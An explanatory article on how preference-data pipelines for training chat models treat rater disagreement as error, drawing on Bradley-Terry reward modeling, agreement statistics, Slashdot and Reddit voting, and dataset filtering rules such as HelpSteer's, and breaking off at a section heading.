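# How rater disagreement gets mislabeled as low quality in preference data

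## Background: how ratings become a reward model

Companies that build chat models train them partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Researchers call these people raters and call the records of their choices preference data. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took its standard form in 2022, when OpenAI used it to train a model called InstructGPT. It is appealing because most people can say which of two replies they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a kind reply or a clear explanation.

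Raters comparing the same two answers don't all prefer the same one. The usual practice is to accept the majority's choice and treat the minority's votes as mistakes. Some of them are mistakes, but others come from raters who read both answers carefully and wanted something different, and the two kinds of vote look the same in the data.

### From a vote to a chat model

MultiPref, a public preference dataset, includes the user question "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One answer is a refusal, on the ground that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to correct an animal's behavior. The other lists some methods. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the pair as an example of a comparison that divides raters. Suppose three raters prefer the refusal and a fourth strongly prefers the list. The comparison is then contested, meaning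 that raters hold opposite preferences and at least some hold them strongly.

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as a set of 10,461 comparisons. Four raters judged each one, two with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. They recorded which answer they preferred overall and how clearly, and which was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. Combining these judgments into one label is called aggregation, and MultiPref's official label keeps only the majority's overall choice. A three-to-one vote for a refusal therefore becomes "refusal preferred", as would a four-to-none vote.

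Few datasets offer even that much. The more recent *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has three to five raters per comparison and drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. But Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public preference datasets either use a single rater or merge several raters' judgments into one consensus label. With a single rater, disagreement never shows up. If only the fourth rater had judged the pet question, the label would have been the opposite.

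The strength of a rater's preference also tends to be lost. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale, which runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, which has no tie. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training.

Developers then train a reward model on the labels. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for any question and answer. Next, the chat model answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Raters take no part in this last stage, so their views on disciplining pets reach the chat model only through the scores.

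Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs, but it uses the same formula for preferences. AI models now supply many of the judgments that people used to make, but Lambert reports in the September 2026 version of his book that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, which is presumably where people differ most.

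### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from wins and losses to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

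Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the recorded choice. Suppose the reward model currently scores the refusal 2 points higher. If the label also favors the refusal, the penalty is 0.13. If the label favors the answer that complies, the penalty is 2.13, about seventeen times as large. The algorithm then adjusts the reward model's parameters slightly to lower the total penalty over all pairs.

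The formula gives each answer one score and has no term for the person judging. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) formalizes this by starting from a single "implicit reward oracle" that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. All raters share that scale. If the gap between the two pet answers corresponds to 75%, then under this assumption every rater would choose the refusal three times in four, and the fourth rater chose the other answer by chance. But the same 75% would result if three quarters of raters always chose the refusal and one quarter never did.

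The formula therefore models disagreement as random variation around a common judgment. Zhang and colleagues call this a standard assumption of reward modeling and argue that it is wrong for most disagreements. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list the assumptions behind the whole pipeline: that each person has a preference about the answer in front of them, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree.

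The formula is still a reasonable tool when one answer is plainly better and raters differ only because some of them were tired. Random variation around a shared scale is a fair description of that disagreement, but disagreement over the pet question is harder to describe that way.

### Measuring agreement

Dataset builders usually report how much their raters agree, but raw percentages can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 answers acceptable and the rest unacceptable, and they give the same verdict on 84. If they had marked answers at random at those rates, they would both say "acceptable" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "unacceptable" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would be expected to agree on 82 answers. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved, which here is (0.84 −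 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.12 for the same two raters. It works with any number of raters and with missing judgments. Like weighted versions of kappa, it can also treat a near miss as less serious than a flat contradiction. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted kappa and found values of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, another widely used preference dataset.

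Those low numbers don't necessarily mean that the raters did poor work, as an experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) shows. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, they randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and agreed 73.9% of the time (kappa 0.20). The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7% of the time (kappa 0.78). The third group got the same question as the second but only a short definition, and did no better than the first (72.5%, kappa 0.15).

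Because raters were assigned to the groups at random, the gap comes from the task and can hardly be due to one group being more careless. Röttger and colleagues conclude that when designers invite personal judgment, an agreement statistic can at best measure how subjective the task is, not the raters' performance or the quality of the data. The second group's high agreement shows only that people applied the guidelines consistently, which they could also have done with bad guidelines.

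### Four causes of a split vote

Why might the fourth rater have preferred the answer that complies?

The rater may have clicked the wrong button, skimmed the refusal, or guessed because they had no opinion. People guess more often than one might think. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research going back to 1964 in which many respondents gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months later. These are all errors, meaning judgments that the rater would not stand by.

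That definition can be tested. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four raters decide whether one sentence follows from another in 500 sentence pairs and write a short explanation for every label they chose. At least a month later, the same raters judged all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if the rater who chose it no longer accepted any of the explanations for it. Raters upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Removing the errors raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so slips accounted for part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The researchers had picked sent

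 pairs on which earlier raters disagreed, so these figures don't carry over to ordinary data. Raters also saw their colleagues' explanations next to their own, so some may have changed their minds instead of spotting a slip.

The question may also have been ambiguous. "Physically discipline" might mean hitting a dog or holding it back by the collar. A rater who assumed the second meaning could reasonably find the refusal preachy and irrelevant. The task is underspecified, because both answers respond to a legitimate reading of what the user wrote. A clearer example from Zhang and colleagues is the request "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One model described itself as a database server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

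The rater may also have understood the user but read the instructions differently. Most rating tasks ask which answer is more helpful, and Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. A rater who takes it to mean informative will choose the list of methods. One who thinks a helpful reply looks after the user's real interests, or the dog's, will choose the refusal. Repeating the question won't expose this difference, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

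Finally, the raters may agree on what everything means and still want different things. Some people think a light smack is acceptable, and some dislike being lectured by software whatever the topic. Raters also differ on more trivial matters. When two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one wrote 356 words and the other 53, and raters split over which answer was better. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives a weightier hypothetical example, in which a user is struggling with a loss and one group of people wants a reply that affirms the user's faith while another wants a secular one. The paper also points out that raters can only disagree about the answers they see. When four answers at a time were sampled from each of 21 models, on average only 15% of the sets contained even one that leaned toward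 traditional values, so recorded disagreement probably understates the real amount.

The last two causes, different readings of the criterion and different tastes or values, can together be called viewpoint, meaning a stable difference between raters, political or not. I group them because in both cases the rater did the job properly and would give the same answer tomorrow, which is what matters for deciding whether the judgment was poor. Ghafouri and colleagues would object to this grouping, and they have a fair point about remedies, since a misunderstood criterion calls for a better question, while real differences in values may call for models that adapt to different users.

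Disagreement caused by an underspecified task fits neither heading. The rater's choice isn't an error, because the rater could defend it, but it may not reflect anything stable about the rater either. The same person might picture a smack on Monday and a tug on the collar on Tuesday, and one more sentence from the user could resolve the disagreement.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build a similar distinction into a statistical model. In the ordinary version, each item has one true label, and every departure from it is some form of error. In their extended version, each rater has a personal truth for each item, made up of the shared interpretation plus a personal deviation, and error means failing to report that personal truth. They give the example of two imaginary raters who judge on two occasions whether remarks are offensive. On "You're being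 ridiculous", one says offensive both times, the other says not offensive both times, and each later affirms the verdict, so they interpret the remark differently. On "Oh, that's just perfect", both change their answers between occasions and neither can settle on a view, so the remark itself is ambiguous. In a third case, one rater calls a remark offensive but later disowns that verdict and otherwise agrees with the other rater, so the disagreement was a momentary slip. A single round of voting could show the same one-to-one split in all three cases.

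### What would make a dissent poor?

Each of the four causes can leave a rater in the minority, so being outnumbered isn't enough to call a rater's judgment poor.

A written rule is a better candidate. A company may decide that its model should never help anyone hit an animal, and tell raters to choose accordingly. A rater who prefers the list of methods has then failed to apply the rule, even if the preference is sincere. Röttger and colleagues consider this a legitimate way to collect data, and one in which disagreement is useful because it shows that either raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. But a choice can only violate the rule if the rule settles the case, and *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily it can fail to. In the paper's example, two answers to a travel question each satisfy two of four criteria. The rule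 doesn't specify how much weight each criterion gets, and either answer can win by 0.70 to 0.30 depending on the weights. Likewise, if the instructions for the pet question ask for helpfulness and harmlessness without ranking them, the fourth rater has broken no rule.

Pan and colleagues also predicted each MultiPref rater's overall choice from the criterion scores, naming a winner only when one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Across 2,707 comparisons, predictions from the rater's own scores were wrong 0.6% of the time, while predictions from the average scores of the other three raters were wrong 28.8% of the time. Raters' verdicts nearly always followed from their own views of how helpful, truthful and harmless the answers were, and they differed from other raters on those criteria. This is some evidence against carelessness, but it is not decisive, because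 a rater who picks a favorite first can fill in the other scores to match.

The remaining ground for calling a rating an error is that the rater changes their mind about it, as in the experiment with the sentence pairs. This is the most direct test of error, but most datasets don't allow it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

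## Votes on discussion sites: quality, agreement and metamoderation

Few preference datasets let raters reconsider their own judgments. Another way to check a rating is to ask other people whether it was fair, as the technology news site Slashdot has done for more than twenty years. Slashdot's users rate comments for quality, but its operators acknowledge that some users push an agenda instead. Discussion sites have recorded far more ratings than any experiment, and some of their votes have ended up in preference data.

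### How Slashdot's system works

Every comment on Slashdot has a score between -1 and +5. Most comments by registered users start at +1, and anonymous ones start at 0. The starting score also depends on the author's "karma", a reputation score that users build partly by posting comments that others rate highly. Authors with very high karma can start at +2, and those with very low karma at 0 or -1.

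Slashdot gives some users with high karma five points to use within three days. It calls these users moderators, but they are raters in the sense used here. Each point moves one comment up or down one step, and the rater must pick a reason from a list. Reasons such as "Insightful", "Informative" and "Funny" raise the score, while others such as "Offtopic", "Troll" and "Overrated" lower it. The scores determine what people read. In 2003, the default view hid replies that scored below +4.

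Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* states that "simply disagreeing with a comment is not a valid reason to mark it down," so the list of reasons does not include "Disagree". A rater who breaks this rule has to choose another label, and so records a difference of opinion as "Troll" or "Overrated". "Troll" is easy to misuse because Slashdot defines it as a prank comment meant to provoke indignant or confused responses, and a sincere opinion can provoke indignation too.

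Slashdot's remedy is metamoderation, in which logged-in users mark a random selection of past ratings as fair or unfair. They see each comment with the rater's stated reason and can open the surrounding discussion for context. Any logged-in user can metamoderate unless their account is among the newest 7.5%. Slashdot tells metamoderators not to worry about whether a comment was really "Insightful" or merely "Informative", because both ratings add one point.

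The verdicts can affect whether a user gets to rate again. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) reports that users whose ratings were controversial or at odds with other members' opinions did not get to rate again. That is a sensible way to remove vandals, but it would also remove a conscientious rater with unusual views.

### Two months of ratings

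Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analyzed Slashdot's logs from May 31 to July 30, 2003. In that time 24,069 users made 293,608 ratings, and 18,799 users made 1,576,937 metamoderations, more than five for every rating. They asked whether users shared a notion of a good comment, or whether tastes differed so much that each reader would need personal recommendations.

Metamoderators agreed with 92% of the ratings they checked, a broad but imperfect consensus. They agreed with 94% of upward ratings but only 77% of downward ones, so they were almost four times as likely to object to a downward rating as to an upward one. Because 79% of all ratings were upward, the overall figure mostly reflects those. The 77% figure is more relevant to the question of dissent and quality.

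For 72% of raters, metamoderators approved of more than five-sixths of their ratings, although only 14% of raters never received an "unfair". Metamoderators disagreed more often than not with 453 raters, about 2% of the pool. The logs don't show whether these raters were careless, malicious or simply outnumbered, and the system had no way to treat the three cases differently.

Another measure of disagreement is the share of comments that some raters rated up and others rated down. This share was 15% among all rated comments, but 48% of those had only one rating and so could not show disagreement. Among comments with at least two ratings, the share was about 29%.

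Even this figure is hard to interpret, because a Slashdot rating is relative to the comment's current score. Suppose two raters both think a comment deserves +3. If one finds it at +1 and the other at +5, they will rate it in opposite directions even though they agree on what it deserves. Slashdot has the label "Overrated" for this situation, as when several people promote a decent joke at the same time and send it to the top. So some of the 29% isn't disagreement about quality, and the logs don't show how much.

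Lampe and Resnick also checked whether other raters corrected bad ratings. Metamoderation applies to the rating and doesn't restore the comment's score, so another rater has to move the score back. Among ratings that at least two-thirds of metamoderators considered unfair, other raters reversed only 34% of the upward ones and 40% of the downward ones.

Raters were more likely to reverse an unfair downward rating when the comment was still easy to see. They reversed 57% of these ratings when the comment's score was +4, but only 25% when it was -1. They reversed 33% of those on the first fifth of comments in a discussion and 12% of those on the last fifth. This is probably because raters, like other readers, can hide low-scoring comments, so they never see the ones they could correct. A good comment could therefore stay hidden after one unfair rating, even though metamoderators had recognized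 the mistake.

### The limits of a "fair" verdict

Slashdot's metamoderators came from the same community as its raters, so their judgments don't establish that at least 77% of downward ratings were about quality. In the 2003 logs, 66% of metamoderators also wrote comments. If most users of a site share a bias, most metamoderators will share it too and pass biased ratings as fair.

Slashdot's metamoderation figures could arise even if everybody ignored the rule and voted purely on agreement, both as a rater and as a metamoderator. If 96% of users shared one outlook, two random users would have the same outlook 92% of the time (0.96² + 0.04²). Metamoderators would therefore call 92% of ratings fair, which is Slashdot's overall figure. If 87% shared the outlook, they would call 77% fair, which is its figure for downward ratings. The real Slashdot was surely not like this, since its users argued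 about many things and plenty of comments really were spam or pranks, but the agreement rates alone can't rule it out. A polite defense of Microsoft would have made a good test case, because Slashdot has a special interest in open-source software.

A metamoderator who likes the opinion in a comment may also call a deserved "Offtopic" rating unfair. Metamoderators rejected 23% of downward ratings, but the share that mislabeled dissent as low quality could be higher or lower. As with the detailed guidelines in the hate speech experiment, agreement alone can't show whether the standard was good.

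To detect the influence of viewpoint, one needs to know something about the raters' views and compare how they treat friends and opponents.

### Ratings across political lines

Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) made that comparison in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, a study of Twitter's pilot program for fact-checking by ordinary users, Birdwatch. Participants judged whether tweets were misleading and wrote notes to explain why. Other participants then rated whether the notes were helpful. Birdwatch later became Community Notes, which now requires agreement between raters who usually disagree.

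Participants were more likely to evaluate a tweet negatively if its author was on the other side politically, and more likely to rate a note unhelpful if its writer was. Partisanship predicted both kinds of judgment far better than the content of the tweets and notes did. The finding about notes is particularly relevant to metamoderation, because rating a note means judging someone else's judgment.

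Still, a partisan judgment can be correct. Professional fact-checkers evaluated 57 of the tweets that participants had flagged as misleading, and MIT Sloan reports that at least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases. The standard is lenient and the sample is small, but the result makes sense because people who want to find fault with their opponents look harder and sometimes find real errors. Martel describes partisanship as a good incentive to check facts. On this reading, partisanship does harm mainly when people overlook errors on their own side. In preference data, a vote can likewise come from a rater's viewpoint and still correctly identify the worse answer.

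The forum site Reddit has a simpler system than Birdwatch or Slashdot. Any user can vote a post or comment up or down, anonymously and without giving a reason. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) lists some reasons a comment might attract downvotes: it may break a norm, be off-topic, take little effort, repeat an earlier post, be malicious, or express a viewpoint that doesn't conform. A downvote lowers the score by the same amount whatever the reason.

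In the survey for *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), Reddit users said they were likely to upvote 83.0% of the viewpoints they agreed with and 65.4% of those they didn't. On a seven-point scale, their average likelihood of upvoting was 5.63 for viewpoints they agreed with and 4.93 for the others. This moderate gap suggests that many people are willing to upvote a view they reject. But the answers are self-reported, and most people like to think they are fair. The figures also concern withholding an upvote, which is milder than casting a downvote.

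Users expect downvotes from opponents. In interviews for *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), people who discuss guns on Reddit said they feared taking part in forums with opposing views. Some also feared mass downvoting by outsiders in forums that shared their views. If such fears keep people from posting, vote data will not cover the comments they would have written.

Users of r/unpopularopinion, a Reddit forum, are supposed to upvote opinions that really are unpopular, which often means upvoting opinions they disagree with. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) reports one user's view that people instead upvote opinions they like and believe the rest of the world dislikes. The paper also offers more mundane explanations. Reddit's mobile app and its newer design didn't display the reminder of the rule, and popular posts reached people who weren't members of the forum.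 So when votes don't follow a site's instructions, some voters may never have seen those instructions.

Subreddits also have volunteer moderators who can remove comments. Justin Huang, Jangwon Choi and Yuqin Wan estimated the political leanings of moderators and commenters in more than a hundred subreddits. Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. Reddit leans left on average, but Huang said the bias was not limited to one side.

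Observational studies like this have to separate a comment's political views from its civility, because people may be ruder where they feel unwelcome. Experiments can do so more directly. In one series, supporters of a cause, such as one side of the abortion or gun debate, chose which comments to delete from what they believed was an online forum. They deleted more comments that opposed their cause, even when those comments were courteous. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* reports that participants who identified strongly with the cause deleted about 13 to 18% more opposing comments than supportive ones, while the difference for other participants was about 0 to 9%. This is the clearest evidence that disagreement by itself leads people to treat a comment as unacceptable, although the participants were committed supporters of a cause and not typical raters.

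*Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation* found that comments on left-leaning and right-leaning YouTube videos were equally likely to be removed, after accounting for legitimate grounds for removal such as hate speech. This doesn't contradict the finding that individual moderators treat their opponents more harshly, because the study compared the treatment of left and right as a whole. But it does show why a raw difference in ratings between two camps isn't proof of bias.

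### Separate votes for quality and agreement

If people are going to express disagreement anyway, a site can give them a separate button for it. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, did this for comments in 2022, and the related Effective Altruism Forum followed about two months later. Each comment has one score for overall quality (roughly, whether more people should read it) and another for agreement. Only the quality score affects the order of comments and the author's reputation.

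The attraction for anyone who collects ratings is that a good argument for an unpopular conclusion can be recorded as exactly that. One early critic of the system saw a comment of their own at +8 for quality and -9 for agreement. With a single vote, some of the people who disagreed might have voted the comment down, and nobody could have said later what the total meant. (The scores aren't simple headcounts, because users with a better reputation can cast heavier votes.)

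There seems to be no good evidence on whether adding a separate agreement vote makes the quality vote a purer measure of quality. The Effective Altruism Forum's team had planned to test the feature by asking authors to opt in, but this went slowly, so they switched it on for all new threads. The two scores turned out to be strongly correlated. This could mean that people still overrate comments they agree with, that true comments tend to be both useful and easy to agree with, or that widely read comments collect more votes of both kinds. A randomized trial could separate these explanations by giving some threads one vote and others two, then checking whether readers' opinions predict their quality votes less well in the threads with two.

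Some users also dislike the idea of voting separately on quality and agreement. One said that their two votes would match in the vast majority of cases, because they downvote comments that promote bad ideas, which they naturally disagree with. Another argued that agreement should influence the ranking because, other things being equal, they would sooner recommend a comment they agree with. These users don't separate quality from being right, and a second button won't change that. Raters of chat model answers could well feel the same about an answer they consider false, often with good reason.

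### From Reddit votes to preference labels

*Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* (Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turned Reddit votes into about 385,000 comparisons for training reward models. Each comparison consists of a question from one of 18 subreddits, two comments that answer it, and a label for the comment that Reddit users collectively preferred. The label is meant to show which answer is more helpful.

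A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so a higher score alone is weak evidence that readers preferred a comment. The researchers therefore labeled a comment as preferred over another only if it was posted later and still scored higher. They also left out comments that scored below 2.

This is a clever way to get a lot of data cheaply, but it removes nearly all information about disagreement. A comment with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes scores 11, and an earlier one with 9 upvotes and no downvotes scores 10, so the dataset labels the later comment as more helpful, although almost half of its voters marked it down. If its votes were reversed, with 50 up and 60 down, it would score -9 and drop out of the dataset. Researchers can't recover the split because the dataset includes only the net score for each comment.

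The label also describes a comparison that no voter made. Paid raters choose between two answers shown side by side, whereas Reddit users vote on one comment at a time, and the people who voted on the first may not have read the second. Voters are also unrepresentative of readers. *Cura* (2023) draws on the histories of Reddit users who chose to make their votes public, and the most active 10% of those users cast 86% of the votes.

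Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users are disproportionately male and Western, and that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. They also note that users can see a comment's current score before they vote, and that a high score attracts more upvotes. The votes are therefore not independent, and a few early upvotes from people who agree with a comment could have too much influence on its score.

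They also suggest training only on pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as high as the other, and they call these data higher in quality. A model they trained this way on cooking questions predicted the labels better. Some pairs with close scores probably are uninformative, for instance when everyone liked both comments. But others may be close because voters were divided, and the filter discards both kinds. The test only measures how well the model predicts more Reddit votes, so it can't detect any harm from this.

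Others have read the same kind of votes in much the same way:

| Source | Treatment of votes |
|---|---|
| *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) | Anthropic trained early preference models on 1.1 million Reddit pairs and labeled the comment with more upvotes "better" |
| *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) | Treats answers with more upvotes as more useful |
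| *VPO* (2024) | Uses SHP's net scores as vote counts to calculate how strongly people prefer one comment |
| Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* | Counts a higher score on later Reddit posts as higher quality |

The case for treating upvotes as a sign of quality is that they generally go along with usefulness, as *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* argues, citing earlier research. That is plausible for most of SHP. It draws on subreddits chosen because their answers had some objective basis, and two forums about cooking and baking supply a quarter of its comparisons. A downvote for a bad method of making custard is a vote about quality, even if some cooks would defend the method. The concern that votes reflect agreement is greater for r/changemyview, which supplies 41,646 comparisons (11%). People there post an opinion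 and invite others to argue against it. Voters may well reward good arguments for views they reject, since that is the purpose of the forum, but they may also reward the side they were already on.

Disagreement can get into preference labels this way, and it then looks the same as a judgment of helpfulness. How many labels it changes is unknown. Measuring that would require individual votes and the voters' opinions on the topic, and SHP contains neither. It is also unclear how much this matters for the leading chat models, because their developers keep most of their preference data private.

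Researchers still use the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on SHP comparisons from four subreddits and evaluates them with SteamSHP, a preference model that Ethayarajh and colleagues trained partly on SHP. If Reddit's voters favored a particular outlook, the new models could learn it from the labels and SteamSHP could score them highly for it, much as Slashdot's metamoderators could approve of a bias they shared.

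## What data pipelines do with disagreement: the documented rules

Unlike Reddit, which can't choose its voters, a company that pays raters can decide whom to hire, which comparisons to keep and which labels to change. Papers that introduce preference datasets describe many of these decisions. The rules are meant to catch spam and carelessness, but they detect disagreement, so they can also flag a careful rater with an unusual view.

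### Choosing raters by agreement

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the test OpenAI gave to people who applied to rate answers for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive texts, ranked several answers to the same request, and wrote their own replies to delicate requests. The researchers had labeled the same texts and answers, and they measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They used their judgment to choose about 40 contractors, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement on both the flagging and the rankings.

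The researchers wanted people who would notice content that offends different groups, rather than people with uniform views. They acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the preferences of its raters and researchers, not human values in general. But a candidate who ranked answers carefully by a different standard lost points just as one who skimmed them did. The cutoff was also demanding, given that researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

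There is no sign that the test raised agreement among raters. The chosen raters agreed 72.6% of the time, while a second group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a test agreed 77.3% of the time. This doesn't show that screening lowered agreement, because the raters weren't assigned to the two groups at random. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), excluding raters with lower agreement didn't help either.

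Projects continued to screen raters by agreement after InstructGPT. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard screening criteria. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects that promote high-agreement raters to "super raters". For *HPSv3* (2025), which covers preferences between images, 20 professional artists first judged 600 pairs. New raters then had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs, although the artists themselves agreed with one another only 80% of the time.

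Anthropic took a looser approach in 2022 and did not filter its raters by agreement, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of the public documents behind six families of models. Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping to get diverse data. The resulting public dataset, HH-RLHF, has about 160,000 comparisons, and other researchers have since tried to clean it.

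### What an agreement score can't tell apart

To see how screening by agreement can affect a minority, suppose that raters choose between two answers, and that 80% of raters form one group and 20% another. The groups hold opposite preferences on 30% of comparisons and agree on the rest. Careful raters in both groups err 5% of the time. Each rater's score is the share of comparisons on which they match the majority label, which here is always the larger group's view.

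A careful rater from the majority camp scores 95%. A careful rater from the minority camp matches the label on 95% of the shared comparisons, but on the contested ones only by mistake:

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68

Now take a majority-camp rater who guesses at random on 64% of comparisons and gets the others right:

0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

A rater who guesses on 60% of comparisons without reading them, and errs on 5% of the rest, scores 68%. The careful minority rater, who read everything, gets the same score, and both would miss a 75% cutoff. With a 5% error rate, careful minority raters fall below 75% once the two camps disagree on more than about 22% of comparisons. On an entrance test like the one for *HPSv3*, with reference answers that follow the majority view, a careful majority rater would pass more than 99% of the time and a careful minority rater about 18% of the time.

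The minority rater's mismatches are concentrated on the contested comparisons, while the guesser's are spread evenly over all comparisons. Models that score raters within camps use this difference, but a single agreement score discards it.

The example assumes that the same people are always in the minority. If each careful rater were instead in the 20% minority on a random fifth of the contested comparisons, all of them would score about 90% and few would fail. Screening by agreement is therefore most dangerous when viewpoints are stable and affect many comparisons.

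### Dropping comparisons that divide raters

NVIDIA has documented its rules for the HelpSteer datasets unusually well. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters score each pair of answers from -3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They kept the three scores closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. If those three scores spanned more than two points, they discarded the comparison, which removed 10% of all comparisons. They also left out the 22% of comparisons whose average rounded to zero, such as one with scores of -1, -1 and 1.

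Scores of -3, -1, 2 and 3 fail this test because the closest three span four points. But many divided votes pass. Suppose three raters give the pet question a -2, in favor of the refusal, and the fourth gives a +3. The closest three scores are identical, so the comparison enters the dataset as a -2, as if the raters had been unanimous. With five raters, scores of -3, -2, -2, 2 and 3 also produce a -2, although two of the five preferred the other answer.

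Agreement (weighted kappa) rose from 0.489 in the raw scores to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the third. The builders take this as evidence of reliable data, but keeping only similar scores raises agreement however the raters chose them. If five raters toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three will always match, so keeping the three most similar votes gives a kappa of 1 even though the votes are random.

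*HelpSteer3-Preference* applies the same rules to a dataset whose final version has 40,476 comparisons. Its builders explain that a large disagreement suggests the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. The first is a difference of viewpoint and the second is an error, but the rules remove the comparison in both cases. The builders credit their kappa of 0.890 partly to this filtering. They also count the removal of disagreement as an improvement when they grade the quality of earlier datasets.

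NVIDIA left samples with high rater disagreement out of its first public release of HelpSteer2, which had about 10,000 samples. Zhang and colleagues worked with the dataset's creators to restore them and traced most of the disagreement to causes other than mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank note approvingly that the individual ratings are now public.

Clearer instructions don't entirely remove disagreement. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle several kinds of media, a small group of PhD students judged every pair by an explicit written criterion. The researchers had already discarded 23% of samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and they then discarded another 15% because the raters still couldn't reach a consensus.

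Some builders instead drop weak preferences, as Anthropic did in 2022. There is a better argument for doing this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chat models should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had first expressed a slight preference. The researchers therefore tested models only on pairs in which a participant had called one side "much better". Ten people is a small sample, but the evidence that slight preferences are unreliable comes from raters changing their own answers rather than from disagreement between raters. It gives no reason to drop a comparison on which two people have strong, opposite preferences.

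### Majority voting

Zhang and colleagues describe the majority vote as the standard way to combine several raters' labels. It is cheap and easy to explain, and researchers use it for both small studies and large datasets. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) used the majority vote of three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who judged each comparison for one cent apiece. It admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on past tasks. If earlier clients had rejected a worker's answers for disagreeing with other raters, those rejections would lower the worker's approval rate and could exclude them from the study.

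Voting is good at removing independent errors. In the worked example, when the camps agree on a comparison, a single careful rater is wrong 5% of the time, while a majority of three is wrong 0.7% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

On contested comparisons, voting removes the minority's preferences just as efficiently. A randomly chosen rater would pick the minority camp's answer 23% of the time, including errors. A majority vote of three raters would pick it 13% of the time, and a majority vote of nine about 3.5% of the time. Hiring more raters makes the labels more consistent but also brings the minority's share of the contested labels closer to zero.

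A majority vote is a defensible way to make a decision that needs a single outcome. But a pipeline makes a mistake when it treats the result as a measurement of the correct answer and scores the outvoted rater as wrong.

### Letting reward models judge the labels

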